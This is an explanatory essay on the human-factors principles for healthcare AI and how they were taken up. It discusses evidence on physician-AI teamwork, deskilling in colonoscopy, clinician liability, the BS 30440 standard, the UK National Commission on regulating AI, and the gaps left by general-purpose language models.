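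The transcripts from that study are more encouraging than the scores. Physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and left many of its good recommendations out of their answers. If they had added every recommendation to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. This means the physicians and the AI made different mistakes, which is necessary for a team to outperform its best member.

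Designing AI for collaboration might improve clinicians' performance. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot customised to set out the clinician's reasoning alongside its own, with critiques. Clinicians who consulted it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, and those who consulted it for a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant. Because the comparison group had no chatbot, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the collaborative design and how much from access to a capable AI.

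A hospital should test the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together before it claims that human oversight improves accuracy. Oversight may still be worth having where the AI alone scores highest, because scores on prepared cases leave out much of a clinician's work, such as examining the patient and noticing errors in the record.

### Training and the loss of skill

Under the sixth principle, staff should have chances to practise and keep their skills, and a baseline understanding of how the AI works. CIEHF worries that radiologists will lose expertise if software shows them only selected images, since they learn by reading large numbers of routine ones. Ambulance call handlers might stop recognising the breathing sounds of a cardiac arrest. There is already some evidence that "smart" infusion pumps have eroded some nurses' ability to calculate complicated doses. A nurse who no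 longer does these calculations will find it harder to question the pump's dose, or to work one out when the pump fails at night.

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

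The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it.

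There are reasons to be careful with this result. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the extra workload could explain some of the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most, found per examination did not change.

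Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

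| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved significantly with AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, but the trial could have missed a modest change because three of the inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

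The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. It also seems unlikely that someone with almost three decades of practice would forget within a few months how to spot a polyp. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less focused and less motivated. This is only partly reassuring for hospitals, which will normally keep the software running and need doctors' unassisted skill when it breaks down. The Polish design is closer to that situation. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems fair.

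CIEHF recommends regular manual work and simulation as remedies. It admits that manual work may be hard to arrange, because a hospital that has bought an automatic pump is unlikely to want staff calculating doses by hand. Simulation is easier to schedule and can include the failure itself. Staff also need to learn which settings they can change, where the tool is unreliable and what its errors look like.

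In 2022 Sujan and colleagues added that training should be accessible and flexible, and that staff should have protected time for it during working hours, though they don't say how much. Protected time matters because training is work. If nurses have to learn about the pump at home, the hospital has shifted some of the burden of automation onto them.

CIEHF also warns that training must not draw attention away from good design. A hospital could teach every nurse that the pump can't detect drugs given by hand, and remind them each year, but it would do better to buy a pump that prompts nurses to report such drugs before it changes a dose.

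### Relationships between people

The white paper's seventh principle is "relationships between staff and patients". Sujan and colleagues renamed it "relationships between people", although their example is still about staff working away from the patient. The new title fits the pump better, because losing the second check changes how nurses deal with each other. It also covers CIEHF's earlier question about nurses' status, which was whether they will become supervisors of pumps, or do more personal care and have less authority over medicines.

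Politicians have promised that AI will improve these relationships. CIEHF quotes a January 2020 speech by Matt Hancock, then health secretary, about giving clinicians back "the gift of time". If software takes over routine tasks, a nurse could spend longer explaining a treatment or talking to the family.

In the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*, Sujan writes that a nurse checking an infusion pump can also find out how the patient is really feeling. Once AI adjusts the pump, the nurse loses that reason to come to the bedside. The nurse may spend the time saved on other patients, on paperwork or on supervising several pumps from a desk, and the patient may end up more isolated. Sujan and colleagues add that clinicians may instead spend the time dealing with the AI.

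For *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 hospital doctors in the Netherlands. The doctors thought AI could free time for patients but feared losing skills and room for independent judgement. These are expectations, and the researchers found their interviewees through a project consortium that included an AI company. A hospital could check whether AI frees time for patients on its own wards by recording how long nurses spend with them before and after the pumps arrive. If contact falls, managers can schedule visits unrelated to the equipment.

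### Ethics and who answers for an error

The eighth principle is the broadest and least specific. CIEHF lists eleven headings, adapted from a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. It also summarises the European Union expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines begin with an assessment of fundamental rights, such as whether the system discriminates, and turn four ethical principles into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. Organisations can assess themselves against an accompanying checklist.

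These headings help a buyer remember what to ask, but give little guidance when two of them conflict. For instance, a pump that records everything nurses do might be safer and more transparent but give them less privacy. Sujan and colleagues see HFE's role as finding out what the different people affected need and expect, which is sensible but leaves someone else to decide on the trade-off.

The principle matters most in practice on questions of responsibility. Sujan and colleagues warn that clinicians may distrust an AI whose logs could be used to blame them. This is part of a wider concern about incident reporting. Staff already leave many safety incidents unreported, and they have less reason to report them if they expect the AI's records to be used against them.

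Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, found that clinicians expect to take the blame. In their project, NHS doctors held mock consultations with actors, using simulated AI tools that ranged from supplying information to recommending a treatment, and all of them agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues call such a clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sinks that cool electronic components, because the clinician absorbs liability for choices that developers and others made earlier. They fear that clinicians will respond by switching the AI off.

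Participants' expectations alone could keep a useful tool out of use, even though they are not evidence of how a court would rule. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, also belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against claims.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that lowers blood sugar, and a busy nurse doesn't enter it in the record. The insulin pump keeps giving insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. The log will show that the entry was missing and that the pump responded correctly to the data it had, but not that the nurse had too many patients, that the manufacturer relied on manual entry, or that the hospital decided not to connect the pump to its prescribing system. An investigator who reads only the log will blame the nurse, who had the least control over any of this.

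Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians must keep their autonomy if they are going to be liable. A doctor using an advisory tool can reject its advice, but a nurse has no decision to make when a pump changes the dose by itself. With such a device, it would be fairer for the manufacturer and the hospital to carry the liability, and for the hospital to tell staff, before connecting the first patient, how investigators will use the logs.

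## What the authors asked for, what was taken up and what critics say

Sujan and his co-authors wanted developers, buyers, funders, regulators and health services to act on the principles. They said developers should treat HFE as part of product design and buyers should ask for evidence from their own setting. A hospital that followed this advice would have tried the Epic Sepsis Model on its own patients before switching on the alerts.

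Sujan and colleagues want funders and regulators to require evidence that people with HFE expertise helped to design and evaluate a tool. They complain that funding calls often describe only the technology. They say that interviewing staff as a tool moves from the laboratory to the ward is useful but can't replace HFE expertise at the design stage. The Thai eye clinics support this view, because Google's engineers chose the image-quality threshold before anyone watched the nurses at work.

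Sujan and colleagues also want regulators to hire HFE professionals alongside the AI specialists they were already seeking, and health services to train staff through the CIEHF learning pathway. Until shortly before 2022, a nurse or safety manager interested in HFE had no formal career structure. The pathway leads, through university study or learning at work, to accreditation as a technical specialist, or TechCIEHF (Healthcare). Sujan and colleagues expect hospitals that employ these specialists to make better decisions about which AI to adopt.

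The requests to funders, regulators and health services would all create work for the CIEHF's members or bring students to its pathway. That is a reason to ask for good evidence, though it doesn't make the requests wrong. The best evidence would be a comparison of tools designed with and without HFE specialists. The Thai clinics and the sepsis model are weaker evidence because they are only examples of failures that a specialist might have prevented.

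### The British standard

The clearest uptake is in BS 30440, a standard for validating healthcare AI that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2023. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's five phases: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. The standard has 18 assessment criteria, including fairness and carbon impact, each made up of clauses that an auditor can check. HFE is part of all five phases.

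A supplier first compares its development process with each criterion and plans how to close any gaps. It gathers written evidence as it builds the product, and an external auditor judges whether that evidence meets the clauses. The standard is voluntary, so it binds suppliers mainly when buyers require it. BSI (2023) suggests that healthcare organisations make certification a condition of procurement.

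BS 30440 also covers products that medical device law leaves out, such as software for logistics or for planning a hospital's resources. This is an advantage because, as Sujan and colleagues pointed out in 2022, AI tools outside device regulation outnumber those within it, and most existing guidance, scattered over hundreds of documents, concerned regulated devices.

Haider Husain, who chaired the panel for the standard, says in a statement on the University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare* that the standard's HFE content includes usability, consistency, training, explanation, control, automation bias and over-reliance. Three of the white paper's principles are easy to recognise in this list. Husain does not mention situation awareness, workload, teamwork or relationships, although the standard may cover them under other headings. These would be harder to audit, because an auditor can read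 a training plan at a desk but has to watch people work, or rely on someone who has, to judge whether a tool disrupts a team.

The white paper's share of the credit is less clear. The University of York says it "influenced" the standard. Sujan went further in his 2024 profile for the university, saying the white paper led to the inclusion of HFE. Husain instead credits working with the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, the York partnership that helped fund the white paper. The standard's overview lists eight references, including Sujan's 2019 article on human factors but not the white paper or the 2022 paper.

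None of these sources is independent. BSI was a partner in the white paper, and Husain and Sujan wrote the overview with five colleagues. Most likely, people who had argued for HFE in the white paper also argued for it while BSI was developing the standard. That is still influence, and probably more effective than publishing a document, but it makes the white paper's own effect hard to separate from that of its authors.

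The number of certified products and the number of contracts that require certification would show whether the standard has changed anything in hospitals. BSI explains how an audit can lead to certification, but its description of BS 30440:2023 doesn't mention any certified products or a later edition.

### Readers and researchers

According to York, CIEHF counted around 2,500 page visits and downloads in the white paper's first year. Someone who opened the page and then saved the file may have been counted twice, and a download doesn't show that a developer changed a product. Sujan calls the white paper one of the CIEHF's most successful publications. That can be true despite the modest figure, since a specialist professional body can reach the people who write standards without a large readership.

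Researchers are also doing the kind of study CIEHF recommends. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) studied a cardiothoracic intensive care unit as the first step in developing a tool to predict complications such as stroke and kidney injury. Over three days, they spent 25 hours interviewing 14 nurses, doctors and other clinicians and observing the unit, including a ward round, a change of shift and a patient's arrival from the operating theatre. They found that a tool would need to add clinical value, earn the team's trust and fit into existing work without adding many alarms, clicks or notes.

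CIEHF would recognise all of that, but Barry and colleagues related their findings to the Technology Acceptance Model, which focuses on how useful and easy to use people think a technology is, and then proposed their own framework. They treat AI as one part of a sociotechnical system, but many researchers share that view, so their study is poor evidence of the white paper's influence.

### The National Commission

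The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was the latest test of whether UK regulators would take up human factors. The independent group, announced in September 2025, advised the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. That winter, it asked the public, clinicians and industry for evidence.

MHRA's (2026) summary of the 761 responses does not mention CIEHF, Sujan or human factors by name, but respondents raised several of the same concerns. Healthcare professionals warned that a lack of AI-specific training could increase automation bias, and said that heavy workloads contribute to the underreporting of safety incidents. Many respondents wanted manufacturers, healthcare providers and clinicians to share liability. Between 77% and 88% of respondents, depending on the group, thought current liability law was insufficient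 or had gaps.

Two of the white paper's partners, BSI and the charity Patient Safety Learning, are on the list of organisations that responded. CIEHF is not, though organisations could choose to stay off the list. Patient Safety Learning, which had backed the white paper in 2021, put the paper's main argument to the Commission. It said the NHS should make a systems approach central to how it procures, designs and configures AI, and that regulation should reflect this.

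The Commission's final report came out on 10 September 2026. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), its chair and deputy chair describe their work as "people-centred rather than tech-centred". HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade-press summary, quotes the Commission's view that AI products may "depend on the data, workflows, people and organisations around them". This view is close to the systems perspective. The Commission also wants contracts to set out what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each do about risk, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden once a tool is in use.

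The National Commission also recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on including human factors when they develop, design and test AI devices, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, as recorded in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

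The MHRA already had similar plans, so this may not be due to CIEHF. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, a law firm's briefing from before the Commission reported, says that the agency would issue guidance on human-centred design, with a focus on human factors and usability. The reasons for crediting CIEHF are that Sujan works at HSSIB and that he said in 2024 that his centre at York was working with the MHRA to bring systems thinking into its activities.

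The MHRA's own trials also gave it reasons to look beyond accuracy figures. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a scheme for testing how to regulate AI devices, concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately represent performance in real use. The MHRA could have reached that conclusion from its trials alone, so the resemblance to the white paper shows that the idea has become more widely accepted, but not that the white paper influenced the regulator.

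The recommendation also falls short of the 2022 requests. Sujan and colleagues wanted regulators to require HFE expertise from applicants and to have it on their own staff. Guidance can describe good practice to manufacturers, but the MHRA will still need people who can judge whether manufacturers have followed it.

### Principles that are hard to fail

The principles are easy to agree with, and a manufacturer would find most of them difficult to breach. In the 2022 wording, designers have to "consider" situation awareness, protection against automation bias and the effect on relationships. They have to assess workload, but the principles set no limit on it. The principle on ethics lists challenges but doesn't require anyone to address them. A manufacturer could meet much of this with a few pages of documentation, without changing the product.

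The principles are also not ranked, so they don't help a hospital choose a system when two of them conflict. For example, an explanation may help a doctor catch an error but take time to read, which satisfies one principle at the expense of another.

CIEHF's defence is that the white paper is not a how-to guide. Leaving out fixed numbers also makes sense because clinics differ so much. The updated Epic model needed very different alert thresholds at different sites, so a single national cut-off would have suited few hospitals.

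But hospitals could all follow the same procedure even if their numbers differ. CIEHF recommends methods for measuring workload and awareness, and could have added a rule for acting on the results. For example, before a trial, a hospital could measure its nurses' workload and decide how large an increase it would accept, then withdraw the tool if the increase was larger. BS 30440 partly fills this gap because its clauses give an auditor grounds to fail a product.

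### General-purpose language models

The white paper covers machine learning that developers build for a specific task, such as grading photographs of the retina. Clinicians now also use general-purpose language models, and a doctor might ask the same model to summarise a record, draft a letter and suggest a diagnosis.

This makes CIEHF's method harder to apply. Its designers could set out levels of automation for the ambulance call centre because they knew what a call handler does at each stage. With a general-purpose chatbot, someone would have to repeat the exercise for every use, including uses the supplier never intended.

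In their 2023 overview of BS 30440, Sujan and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap. The standard assumes that a supplier either designed the model or can get the design information from whoever did. It did not yet address suppliers that build products on another company's language model and may be unable to explain where that model came from. A supplier that could not explain this would fail to comply unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model, which presumably means tests and controls that the supplier can document for itself.

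The gap matters for AI scribes. HTN reports that, under the MHRA's guidance, scribes fall outside medical device regulation if they are intended only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. BS 30440 was supposed to help with unregulated products, but a supplier whose scribe runs on another company's general-purpose model may struggle to meet the standard. A hospital could therefore buy a scribe that has neither a regulator's approval nor a BS 30440 certificate. HSSIB has begun investigating the use of AI scribes in hospitals and says their implications for patient safety are not fully understood.

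The eight principles are better suited to this than the standard is, because most of them concern the people using the tool. Researchers have measured how scribes affect doctors' workload without knowing how the underlying model was trained. But such results may not hold after the supplier replaces the model, so hospitals would need to repeat the measurements.

MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners discussed AI that might match human professionals in many areas of healthcare, and agreed that regulation should prepare for it now. The white paper's advice on keeping up manual skills is based on the assumption that a clinician can usefully take over when the AI fails. That assumption will be harder to defend when the AI is better than the clinician at most of the job.

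### Is human factors fading?

In 2025, Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma argued that the whole discipline of HFE lags behind AI and relies on old achievements. If they are right, the HFE expertise that funders and regulators require may be out of date.

The white paper gives the critics some support. It relies heavily on Bainbridge's 1983 paper, Endsley's 1995 definition and a 2005 model of teamwork. Sujan and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that there had been few HFE studies of healthcare AI. Some of the most useful fieldwork has come from outside the profession. Google's researchers studied the Thai clinics, and the team in the cardiothoracic unit consisted mainly of computer scientists and design researchers, with a physician assistant and a behavioural scientist.

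Sujan and colleagues had already answered the complaint that the principles are old. They acknowledge that some date from the 1970s and 1980s, but argue that these remain important for healthcare AI. The evidence largely supports them. For instance, Bainbridge's paper would lead a hospital to expect the extra disputes in London's breast-screening test. When an old finding still predicts what happens with new software, that is a reason to consult the people who know it.

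The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Barry and colleagues did three days of fieldwork in November 2023 and published their findings in October 2026, by which time the leading AI models had changed several times. Slow publication is a problem in most academic fields, and what intensive care nurses need from a tool probably changes more slowly than the tools do. But a hospital choosing a scribe this year can't wait three years for a study of it. HFE specialists would be more useful to that hospital if they helped its staff run a short trial on their own wards, which the white paper also asked buyers to demand.
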